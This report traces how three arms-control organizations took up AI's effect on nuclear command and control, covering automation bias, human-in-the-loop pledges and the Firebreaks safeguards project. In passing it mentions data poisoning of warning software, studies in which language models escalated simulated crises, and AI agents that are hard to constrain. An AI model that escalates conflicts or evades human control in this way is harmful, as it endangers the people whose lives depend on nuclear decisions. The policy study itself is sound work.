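# How the Arms Control Association, Pugwash and the Stimson Center Took Up AI

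## The three organizations and the AI question they took up

The Arms Control Association, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs and the Stimson Center are nongovernmental organizations with roots in Cold War arms control. Between about 2018 and 2026, each began working on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly on how it affects the risk of nuclear war. They published articles, held meetings and drafted proposals. An organization can publish a good deal about AI with little lasting capacity to work on it, so it is harder to establish how much capacity the three built. Capacity here means paid staff time, technical knowledge inside the organization, and funding that lasts beyond a single grant.

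The Arms Control Association, based in Washington, was founded in 1971, when American and Soviet negotiators were working toward the first limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. It aims to build public understanding of and support for arms control agreements. It is a membership organization with no official mandate, so it works mainly by informing people. It publishes a journal, *Arms Control Today*, briefs congressional staff and reporters, and presses its positions on officials and diplomats. Its executive director, Daryl Kimball, set out its view of AI in July 2026 before an assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, Italy. Kimball (2026) argued in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that AI in nuclear operations will probably raise the risk of miscalculation, and that governments' promises of human control so far are necessary but too weak.

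Pugwash is an older, international body with many national groups, including a US affiliate. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, on both sides of the Cold War, met in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The method has changed little since. Scientists, and now also former officials and military officers, attend as individuals, talk in private, and take what they have learned home to their governments. Diplomats call such unofficial talks Track II dialogue. Pugwash and one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Its governing council also issues public statements. After the 63rd conference, in Hiroshima in November 2025, the Pugwash Council (2025) reaffirmed the founding aim of abolishing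 nuclear weapons. It also said that governments need a common understanding of how AI applies to nuclear systems before they can set standards or controls.

In 1989, the arms control specialists Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon founded the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington named after Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war during the Second World War. Besides arms control, its researchers study Asian security, the Middle East, UN peacekeeping, trade, and the rivers and dams of Southeast Asia. Its staff try to influence governments through research, private briefings, and meetings between officials and outside experts. Stimson's work on AI began in its existing programs, and much of that work has little to do with nuclear weapons.

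### From the sensor to the order

The nuclear side of the question concerns nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state controls its nuclear weapons and, if its leader gives the order, uses them. The system has to carry a genuine order even during an attack, and it has to prevent an unauthorized launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on NC3 estimates that the American system alone comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that other states keep their arrangements opaque and use the term NC3 differently. In China it refers mainly to software for command and control.

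In early warning, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars then pick up the missiles in flight. Automation has been part of this step for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning systems that use rule-based AI, meaning instructions that programmers wrote in advance, to identify a launch and its trajectory and pass both to human operators for validation. A newer tool, the North American Aerospace Defense Command's Pathfinder, combines readings from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Previously, the data sat in separate systems, and operators could not see it all together.

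At the assessment stage, officers must decide whether the signal is an attack, where it came from and where it is heading. AI could filter the data for them, flag unusual activity and estimate how likely an attack is. It can also report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Su and colleagues add that there have been very few nuclear crises, so developers have little real data on which to train a model for the next one.

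**Conference.** If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency call with the secretary of defense and military advisers. An earlier *Defense Primer* from the Congressional Research Service (2021) puts the flight time to the United States at around 30 minutes for a land-based missile and perhaps half that for one fired from a submarine near the coast. The United States would have to complete every step within that time to retaliate before the incoming weapons damaged its forces or its command system. Analysts estimate that the president would have under 10 minutes of it to take in the warning and choose a response. This stage is the natural place for a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, filters or ranks information and options for a person who then decides. Kimball describes one version, in which algorithms devise possible countermoves as the attack unfolds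 and leaders receive them as a menu. Specialists call this adaptive targeting.

**Decision.** The president alone can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control explains that advisers may counsel the president but must transmit and carry out the order once the president has decided. AI has no formal part in this step. Its influence comes earlier, through what the president sees and hears before deciding.

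The order to use nuclear weapons goes to bombers, submarines and missile silos, whose crews check that it is genuine before they act. AI could help route messages around damaged links or validate them. In principle, it could also issue the order itself, which is the least likely scenario but the one most people think of when they hear "AI and nuclear weapons". Mishra and Reiner note that most nuclear-armed states have policies requiring human judgment and authorization, and that the AI now going into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of narrow tools for jobs such as monitoring, translation and maintenance.

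AI could process sensor data faster and detect an attack sooner, giving leaders more time, as Su and colleagues grant. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, also lists predictive maintenance and operational planning among the gains, alongside serious risks inherent in machine learning. If leaders use the extra time to deliberate, AI makes a mistaken launch less likely. Kimball expects the time to be used to speed up operations instead, which would leave people less able to oversee the decisions and the plans behind them. Nobody outside the governments concerned can settle this by observation, because the relevant procedures are secret and real tests of them are rare.

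### A person who cannot check

The usual answer to these worries is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make or approve any decision to use nuclear weapons. A hypothetical case shows that this requirement can mean little.

A president takes a call in the middle of the night. Software has merged the readings of several hundred sensors and reports an incoming attack with 95 percent confidence. A second program lists three responses and recommends one. She has seven minutes to decide. The officers on the line see the same merged data, and none of them can explain how the software arrived at 95 percent. She approves the recommended option, so a human has made the decision, but she had no way to check whether the recommendation was sound.

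Her trust in the figure would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, especially under time pressure. A good record for the software would also reassure her more than it should. For example, a warning system that raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000 would still produce three or four false alarms in a century. If there were also one real attack in that century, and the system caught it, most of its alarms would have been false.

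The standard real case dates from 1983, when a partly automated Soviet early-warning system called Oko malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because the screen showed only a handful of missiles, far too few for a serious first strike, and ground radars had detected nothing. Merging every sensor into a single assessment may well improve accuracy on an ordinary day, but it can also remove the separate evidence an officer needs to check the system's output. Kimball quotes a related point from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan said in *Arms Control Today* in 2025 that the cohesive picture AI builds "may create false confidence" in the information behind a leader's decisions.

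An adversary can also distort the picture by corrupting the data on which a model trains, a technique known as data poisoning. The error might go unnoticed, since even the model's designers often cannot trace how an input led to a conclusion. Su and colleagues also cite several studies and war games in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, pushed simulated crises toward escalation or nuclear use. No government has said that it would give a chatbot such a role, but the findings are still relevant to decision support because the shortage of real crisis data tempts developers to use general language models instead.

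AI outside the nuclear forces also matters because of entanglement. Nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, networks or bases, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Kimball gives the example of a cyberattack on a conventional command network that the victim interprets as the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of surveillance technology and crisis decisions, attributes the sharing to convenience, lower costs and the added flexibility it gives commanders to use early-warning and communications systems in conventional operations too.

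South Asia came close to a physical version of this in May 2025. According to Su and colleagues, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistani targets, including an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The missile's speed and the short distance contributed more to that danger than its AI guidance did. But a state that has had so little time to decide has a strong reason to want software that can make the judgment faster, which is the incentive that worries arms controllers most.

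### What governments have promised

US policy documents were slow to address AI. Mishra and Reiner observe that the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention it directly and referred only to new technologies for displaying information and analyzing data. The three organizations had no formula to work with until four years later, when France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. The paper does not mention AI either, but the word "informing" is important because it extends the promise to the earlier stages of warning and assessment, where AI is being introduced.

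Most later texts are narrower. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). That gave the statement diplomatic weight, as did the involvement of China, which had not been party to the 2022 paper. But the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the president in the example above would have complied with it in full.

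She would also have complied with American law. The *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, the annual defense bill, became law on December 23, 2024. In Section 1638, Congress declared it US policy that AI should leave intact the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The section also covers the functioning of weapons and the validation of messages from commanders. It states policy but imposes no reporting duty or penalty, and in it Congress also praised AI's potential to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient.

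The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, resolution 80/23 of December 1, 2025, is the broadest text and demands human control and oversight of the whole NC3 system, whether or not it includes AI. The resolution, which is not binding, also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out. The Assembly listed shortened response times, automation bias and hallucinations (false model outputs presented as fact) among its concerns, and put the subject on the agenda for its next session.

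The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the opponents, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Britain and France opposed the resolution even though its preamble takes note of their own 2022 formula, as did the United States even though the resolution takes note of what Biden had affirmed with Xi. Their governments seem willing to declare human control in their own words but not to have the Assembly define it for them. Kimball gives another sign that the wording is not firmly fixed, reporting that a 2023 draft of the US-led political declaration on military AI contained the 2022 language on nuclear weapons, which the published version omits.

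US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has become steadily more open about wanting AI. In its 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, the command planned to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. In March 2026 its new commander, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball treats this as evidence of a rush to adopt AI. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Correll was talking about an "AI-first" workforce and the analysis of large data streams, and a command of that size has plenty of data unrelated to attack warning. The US government repeated the human-in-the-loop promise, including the word "informing", in its report to the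 2026 review of the Nonproliferation Treaty. Russia's report gave a similar assurance that human judgment plays the decisive role.

The governments therefore agree on a phrase, but Su and colleagues found that they have yet to define which actions it covers, or whether a person must approve each step or may supervise a system and intervene when something looks wrong. The three organizations set out to work on these questions. The Arms Control Association did so most directly, with proposals that go beyond the human in the loop.

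The three organizations took up AI while their older work on nuclear arms control was going badly. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and that year's Nonproliferation Treaty review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. The same small staffs handle both issues, which leaves them less time for AI.

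## AI in the Arms Control Association's journal and reports

Michael Klare, a retired professor, wrote much of what the Arms Control Association published on AI before 2025. He taught peace and world security studies at five neighboring colleges and universities in Massachusetts until 2018. That December, the association's journal, *Arms Control Today*, published his first article on "emerging technologies", which included AI, autonomous weapons, cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles. Five more articles followed by the end of 2020. The series was the idea of Daryl Kimball, the association's executive director. The association later published updated versions of all six articles as a report, Klare's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023). Klare wrote as a senior visiting fellow and, according to DefenseScoop, also sat on the association's board.

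The journal had covered AI before, mainly as a question about the laws of war. An earlier feature, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, argued for banning autonomous weapons while only precursors and demonstration models existed. Klare (2019) returned to the subject in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, beginning with the Sea Hunter, a 132-foot US Navy vessel with no permanent crew. In a letter the Arms Control Association printed in April 2019, Jonathan Rodriguez, a developer of computerized glasses, objected that the article left out what he saw as the larger danger, the strategic risks of putting AI in command. He imagined a system using its last milliseconds of power to launch nuclear weapons at the entire surface of the Earth. A year later Klare wrote about nuclear command himself, in more sober terms.

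### Klare's forecasts

Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, began with the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2021, which included $7 billion to modernize the nuclear command system, NC3, more than for any of the new bombers, submarines or missiles. He expected leaders to keep the formal authority to launch, rather than lose it to a computer like Skynet, which starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. But he also expected them to rely more and more on software to assess what an enemy was doing and narrow down the possible responses.

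Klare based that forecast on two problems facing commanders. Hypersonic missiles can arrive in as little as five minutes, and many can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so commanders have less time to work out what is coming. They also receive more sensor data than they can read. Both problems give commanders reason to use software that sorts the data and, later, proposes responses. Klare thought conventional forces would get these tools first, through the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control program, which links sensors and weapons across the armed services. Nuclear forces would follow, because the Pentagon planned to connect the two networks. Reports from a conventional battle could then change the computers' assessment of the nuclear threat and raise the alert level.

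His worst case was a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market crashes that competing trading algorithms can set off in minutes. One country's software classifies an ambiguous move as preparation for an attack and triggers precautions. The other country's software detects these and triggers its own, which seem to confirm the first assessment. The exchange escalates before either government can call the other.

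The forecast about conventional forces has held up well. In the 2023 report Klare described an Air Force test from September 2020 in which AI processors interpreted the sensor data, chose a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile. In the first half of 2026 the journal ran a news story, summarized on the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technology* page, in which senior US officials said that an AI decision-support program had identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons to attack them. Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, also confirmed the link to nuclear command. He told senators in March 2022 that part of the joint program was for nuclear command and control and that the two systems had to overlap "to a great extent".

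It is much less clear how far AI has moved into the nuclear system itself, and the association's own authors disagree. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, wrote in the journal in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Kimball wrote there a year later that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. They may partly disagree about what counts as AI, since Mishra and Reiner had already described narrow tools for monitoring and maintenance inside the American system. The public record supports Klare on tools of that kind, but it does not show a president receiving a list of nuclear options that an algorithm wrote. The absence of a flash war is not much evidence against him, because no publicly known crisis has yet pitted two automated nuclear command systems against each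 other.

One of Klare's arguments from 2020 is weaker now. He wrote that machines cannot weigh context, such as whether a sudden redeployment of troops means an attack or a routine rotation, and that they may assume the worst. Current language models can discuss that question at length. The remaining objection is that nobody can be sure how a model reached its answer, or whether it would answer as well in a real crisis.

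Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, also proposed a sequence of responses, because he doubted that any single treaty could cover such different technologies. The sequence started with raising awareness and unofficial meetings of experts on the Pugwash model, moved on to official talks and unilateral restraint, and ended in formal agreements. He put two bans first among the agreements, one on cyber or missile attacks against another state's nuclear command systems and one on swarms of autonomous weapons attacking its submarines or mobile missiles.

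Governments took some of the early steps. In Geneva in September 2021, the United States and Russia set up a working group that Klare expected to consider these technologies, but President Biden suspended the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine five months later. Several nuclear powers have made declarations of human control since 2022, which resemble a step recommended in 2021 by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the White House. Neither ban exists. Klare wrote in 2020 that the bans depended on an easing of tension among the great powers, but relations have mostly worsened since then.

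The 2023 report was also meant to correct an imbalance. Klare pointed out that the commission had spent four pages of a 756-page report on the danger that military AI could escalate a conflict, and most of the rest on adopting AI faster. The trade press repeated his warning, for example in Breaking Defense's *Regulate military use of emerging tech before 'Armageddon,' new report urges* (2023). But the update introduced at least one apparent mistake. In 2020 Klare had written that the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not name more automation as a goal, partly because the existing system was already automated. In the 2023 text, the review does name that goal, but the explanation is unchanged and no longer makes sense, apparently because a "not" was dropped.

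### Escalation that starts in a conventional war

In July 2024 the Arms Control Association urged the Senate to endorse an amendment by Senator Ed Markey that would make it official US policy to keep a human in the loop for all decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its issue brief *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), by Klare and Xiaodon Liang, a senior policy analyst on the staff, explained why that would not be enough. Klare and Liang addressed the brief to the incoming administration. It is dated November 12, one week after the presidential election and four days before Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima.

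Klare and Liang complained that the two main diplomatic efforts on military AI each missed the nuclear danger. UN talks on autonomous weapons dealt mostly with harm to civilians and the laws of war. The US-led political declaration on military AI was voluntary and, by their account, only recommended keeping a human in the loop on nuclear weapons. Their policy brief was wrong on this last point, because the published declaration had dropped the draft's language on nuclear weapons. The gap was therefore wider than they described.

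They divided the risk into two kinds. Crisis stability is low when a state in a confrontation has reason to use nuclear weapons first. Arms race stability is low when a state expects a technical breakthrough to give it a lasting advantage, so its rivals hurry to match it. A rule about who approves a launch has little effect on either, because the pressure builds before anyone asks for approval.

The brief first describes how planning software could lead to escalation. Two nuclear-armed countries are in the opening days of a conventional war, and one wants to damage the other's forces without threatening its nuclear arsenal. Ordinarily, staff officers would check each target for that risk. If a program drafts the plan, and it was trained on poor or incomplete data, it may give too little weight to the fact that a command post also serves nuclear forces. The attack goes ahead, and the other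 side believes that its ability to retaliate is under assault. If the weapons are also autonomous, the people supervising the plan and the people supervising the weapons may each assume that the others are watching for escalation. Keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions would not prevent this, because nobody has made a nuclear decision yet.

Autonomous drones could also make it easier to find the weapons that a country relies on to strike back after a nuclear attack. Klare and Liang thought that missiles carried on trucks would become vulnerable sooner than missile submarines, the usual example, because the sensors needed to find submarines across the oceans are still immature. Finding a truck takes constant surveillance and knowledge of its crew's routines, and drone swarms combined with software that processes radar and satellite data could help with both. A state that feared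 losing its trucks might put more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning, before the incoming weapons landed. During a crisis, defenders might also mistake even an unarmed drone near a launcher for the start of an attack.

The third problem is the data. Real crises are so rare that developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks. Software trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks may learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, which engineers call overfitting. It might then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion set off as a warning, for the start of an all-out attack. Klare and Liang added that data poisoning could backfire, since a state that believed it had blinded its opponent's warning system might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

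They wanted every nuclear power to adopt the human-in-the-loop rule, and made four further recommendations:

- Nuclear powers should keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorize a launch, with a person carrying information from one to the other. They called this a firebreak.
- The United States should rebuild its aging NC3 with the same tasks and layers of human oversight, improving security and reliability without adding software functions it does not need.
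- Nuclear powers should discuss autonomous weapons and decision support in official and unofficial talks, ideally with the United States, Russia and China together.
- Binding international rules should require human oversight of autonomous weapons at all times, and any such weapon that loses radio contact should deactivate itself.

The second recommendation is the most practical, because Congress could act on it through the budget without any foreign government's consent. The firebreak would keep a false alarm from automatically becoming an order, but the person in between could still believe the alarm. Armed forces would strongly resist the deactivation rule, because they want autonomy partly to cope with jammed radio links, and the rule would let an enemy disable a weapon by jamming it. Apart from talks, nothing on the list deals with the hunt for mobile missiles, where the danger comes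 from the technology working as intended. A drone under constant human supervision can follow a missile truck as well as an unsupervised one.

### False confidence

At a conference at Georgetown University in September 2019, Klare asked one of the speakers, Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, whether he had any doubts about AI in nuclear command and control. Shanahan replied that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command was the one area where he paused. He said the technology was immature and the military would need a lot of time to test it. Six years later he wrote for the association's journal, and by then he doubted that testing could settle the matter.

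Shanahan (2025) began *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* by distinguishing two terms that most writers treat as one. Nuclear command and control, or NC2, is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. US doctrine divides it into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out. NC3 is the means of exercising that authority.

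The distinction matters because AI can affect NC2 without being part of NC3. Suppose an analyst uses a language model to help summarize an enemy's intentions, and the summary ends up in the president's briefing. The model has influenced "situation monitoring", yet an inspector who checked every piece of NC3 equipment would find no AI. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan said a staggering number of other networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise. A promise to keep AI out of NC3 would still allow AI in all of those other networks and sensors.

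He then described four risks that make one another worse. The first is that errors cascade. For example, image-recognition software might label a row of fuel trucks as missile launchers. A second program, which ranks threats, accepts the label, and a third writes a summary reporting unusual missile activity. The officer who reads all three sees sources that agree, although they all rest on one mislabeled photograph. Shanahan gave no figures, but if ten steps are each right 99 percent of the time and fail independently, all ten will be right only about 90 percent of the time. The second risk, which he called emergent behavior, is that several models working together may behave in ways that nobody programmed. The third is automation bias, which makes a tired officer less likely to catch any of this. The fourth is that an adversary could add to the confusion with faked video of a leader's statements.

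AI in neighboring systems carries the same dangers, but leaders may not know it is there, which is the source of the false confidence he warned about. A president who receives a machine's assessment as ordinary intelligence has no reason to ask about the machine's role.

Shanahan thought that language models posed a more immediate risk than most people assumed, because government agencies were already trying them out. He considered even the most advanced ones "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, so the charge of brittleness is weaker now, but they are still opaque and there are still few real nuclear crises to learn from. He proposed requiring officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, which would take few resources.

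The last risk was AI agents, programs that pursue goals across networks with little or no supervision. Shanahan expected armed forces to adopt them, and warned that enforcing prohibitions on an agent would be much harder than directing it toward a task. Agents would need both kinds of constraint before they were used in or around nuclear operations, if they should be used there at all.

Shanahan argued that testing beforehand would not be enough, because no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise during a real crisis. War games and tabletop exercises are essential, but they cannot show how hundreds of connected systems and frightened people would behave together. He therefore thought there might be no better case for the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible harm justifies restraint even before it is proven. He wanted senior leaders to begin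 detailed studies at once, covering neighboring systems as well as NC3 and tracing each way AI might influence a decision, from the most likely to the most dangerous. If the combined effects looked bad enough, he thought governments should add guardrails or ban particular uses.

He did not ask for a halt. He thought AI could help with warhead design and weapon safety at little risk, and he granted that it might help stabilize a crisis by improving early warning. In an endnote, he also warned against the opposite of automation bias, the habit of trusting gut instinct over a machine, which he thought could be just as disastrous.

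That concession points to a difficulty in his position, because precaution favors whatever is already in place, and the older warning systems have also produced false alarms. His argument is so stronger against adding new functions than against replacing parts that are failing. He also set no standard for a system to meet. If no simulation can capture a real crisis, it is hard to say what result from his proposed studies would be good enough, and officials who want the software could answer that he has asked for evidence that cannot exist. The closing contrast between people and machines is weaker still, because Shanahan listed deductive reasoning among the things machines cannot replicate, but current models do a good deal of it.

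The association's staff could have written much of this from public sources, which make up nearly all of Shanahan's references, but they lacked his experience. He spent 36 years in the Air Force, set up the Pentagon's first operational AI program, which brought AI into intelligence work, and ran the department's AI center. When he named Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to use AI in intelligence, as a system that could distort nuclear decisions from a distance, he was criticizing work close to his own. Pentagon officials would find it harder to dismiss him as hostile to military technology than to dismiss a peace studies professor. But he retired in 2020, and the article offers no inside evidence about what Strategic Command has installed since.

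### Turning the analysis into demands

By September 2026, Kimball was treating the argument as settled. In the editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) repeated his earlier warnings and his view that promises of human control are too weak because governments have no way of holding one another to account.

Most of the editorial's proposals repeat his July address in Italy. He called on the nuclear powers to commit themselves formally to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and to hold technical talks on automated firebreaks that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He wanted military officials to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check them. He also asked governments to change nuclear policy itself by moving away from plans for a prompt nuclear counterattack and declaring that the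 only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. These changes may matter more than the rest, because a leader who does not have to answer within minutes needs a machine's advice less and has more time to question it.

The audit proposal is the hardest to picture in practice. Kimball did not explain who would grant the auditors access, and José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender had argued in the same journal nine months earlier that governments cannot demonstrate their assurances while the systems stay fully classified.

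Kimball's editorial warned that armed forces could use autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting against nuclear weapons-related infrastructure and so provoke nuclear retaliation. He wrote that India "launched such an attack" in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but cited no source. Su and colleagues give a narrower account, in which the target was an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers, not the centers themselves. AI guidance also does not make a missile an autonomous weapon that selects its own targets. Kimball's claim about India should therefore be treated as unverified. The narrower account still supports his point, since a Pakistani officer watching the missile approach could not have known where it would land.

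### Who writes about AI for the journal

Signed articles and reviews in *Arms Control Today* that deal mainly with AI or autonomous weapons include these, most of them from the Arms Control Association's topic page:

| Date | Author | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Klare | Emerging technologies | Visiting fellow, board member |
| March 2019 | Klare | Autonomous weapons and the laws of war | Visiting fellow, board member |
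| April 2020 | Klare | Automation of nuclear command | Visiting fellow, board member |
| December 2020 | Klare | Strategy for controlling new technologies | Visiting fellow, board member |
| December 2023 | Douglas Shaw | Review of a book on AI and nuclear war | Outside |
| 2024 | Alexander Hoppenbrouwers | The Global South and autonomous weapons | Outside |
| 2025 | Alexander Kmentt | Regulating autonomous weapons | Outside |
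| 2025 | Yanliang Pan and Daihan Cheng | Governing the AI industry | Outside |
| September 2025 | Shanahan | AI in nuclear command and control | Outside |
| December 2025 | Salamanca Friedlaender | Proving human control | Outside |
| July 2026 | Shaw, Stephen Herzog and William Potter | A joint initiative with AI firms and security experts | Outside |
| September 2026 | Kimball | AI and nuclear risk | Executive director |
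| October 2026 | Julia Elizabeth Rodríguez Acosta | AI at the nonproliferation review | Outside |
| Late 2026 | Darryl Scarborough | Safeguards for human launch authority | Outside |
| Late 2026 | Shanahan | Reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations | Outside |

Klare wrote the early features, and people outside the organization wrote most of the later ones. The change brought in a wider range of knowledge, but the news pages depended on Klare for much longer. He reported on the rival diplomatic camps in *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (2023), and wrote four of the AI stories that the Arms Control Association listed between June and December of that year, one of them with a co-author. He was still covering the UN's debates on AI in November and December 2025, according to the Association's record of his work. Over seven years he has built up expertise that the Association will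 lose when he leaves, unless someone on the staff has been learning the subject alongside him.

A monthly journal suits a small office because it can publish experts who were trained elsewhere. Shanahan learned about military AI in the Air Force, and the association only had to edit and publish his writing. As the subject changes, it can look for a general one month and a diplomat the next without hiring either. An article in a journal that officials and congressional staff already read may also reach more of the right people than it would on its author's own website.

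The association did some of its early work through an externally funded project. Shannon Bugos, a senior policy analyst there, wrote *Arms Control Tomorrow*, a staff report on measures to keep new military technologies from turning a conflict nuclear. The German Federal Foreign Office paid for the wider project through the European Leadership Network, a think tank. The association's part ran from March 2021 through December 2022, which gave a staff member time to work through the options for arms control in a way that an outside essayist rarely can.

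Once an outside author has delivered an article, nobody in the office has to keep its claims up to date, test them against new systems or go back to the officials it criticized. Checking articles is also difficult. A specialist editor would probably have caught the mistakes about the Nuclear Posture Review and the political declaration, and spotting them required no technical knowledge of AI. The same few people also fill several roles. Kimball spoke on a panel at the July 2026 assembly of Nobel laureates and contributed reporting to the journal's news story about it, Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). He also wrote the editorial promoting the assembly's appeal in the same issue.

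A journal cannot do the studies that Shanahan called for. Tracing how AI in hundreds of military systems might affect a nuclear decision would take months of work by people who understand both the software and the command procedures, and much of it would require security clearances. For the part that outsiders can do, the association looked for partners at the University of California, Berkeley, and the European Leadership Network who had the technical knowledge it lacked.

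## The Firebreaks project and the safeguards proposed for nuclear command systems

The partners called their joint project Firebreaks, the word Klare and Liang had used in 2024 for a barrier between early warning and launch authority. The partners use the word more broadly, for any measure that would prevent the worst harms of AI in nuclear operations.

Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, pays for the work. In January 2025 it invited proposals on how new technologies affect nuclear risk, and in October it announced seven winners in *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). The Arms Control Association and its partners received $500,000, the largest amount on offer. The foundation's grant record, *Arms Control Association*, dates the award to September 11, 2025, and describes it as one-time funding for 24 months. The grant therefore runs until about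 September 2027 and provides roughly $250,000 a year for three organizations.

The partners justify the project by arguing that researchers have spent a decade describing how AI could cause accidental escalation and much less time working out what to do about it. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the fullest public description of the project, calls earlier work on specific recommendations "tentative and scattershot". It blames this partly on the novelty of military AI and partly on the secrecy of nuclear operations.

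The plan has three stages. First, scholars of AI policy and of nuclear operations draw up a menu of specific safeguards. American experts then try these out in roundtables and tabletop exercises, structured discussions where participants play through a scenario to test a plan. Finally, specialists on the other nuclear-armed states consider whether the same measures would work there. The European Leadership Network will help mainly with this last stage, using its contacts in Europe.

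An exercise by another organization illustrates the method. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), groups of experts worked through four imaginary worlds that differed in how much AI the nuclear powers used and how closely people supervised it. In each world they discussed strategic warning, adaptive targeting and decision support. The organizers invented the scenarios so that nobody would have to discuss classified systems.

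Such an exercise can show designers which safeguards people would not put up with, for example if the players acting as the president's advisers keep skipping a required check because it takes four minutes. But it cannot show whether real software would fail, and the players know that no missiles are coming. Shanahan had made much the same point about war games in the journal just before the grant began.

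The last stage matters because the menu will start from American arrangements. Shanahan (2026) acknowledged in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that no other nuclear power organizes its decisions exactly as the United States does. Distance also matters, because requiring an officer to review a warning before passing it on takes up little of the available time when a missile needs 30 minutes to arrive, but Pakistan had well under a minute to judge some of the Indian missiles in May 2025.

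### The partners and their output so far

Xiaodon Liang, who wrote the 2024 brief with Klare, coordinates the project. In *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), a set of Carnegie Corporation of New York interviews with grantees, he said that some AI failures have technical solutions but others may need more human intervention or oversight. He added that the appropriate authorities must be able to understand and audit any solution they adopt. Julia Berghofer of the European Leadership Network said in the same interviews that few nuclear experts have a strong background in machine learning, and few AI experts know much about nuclear weapons.

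The technical partner is therefore important, and it has changed. In October 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York named the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment and the European Leadership Network as partners. The current project pages, including the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks*, list the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California in place of the Center. Carnegie's interviews, published two weeks after its announcement, included a scholar from the Berkeley lab, so the lab had probably joined by then. Neither Carnegie nor the partners explain the change in these announcements.

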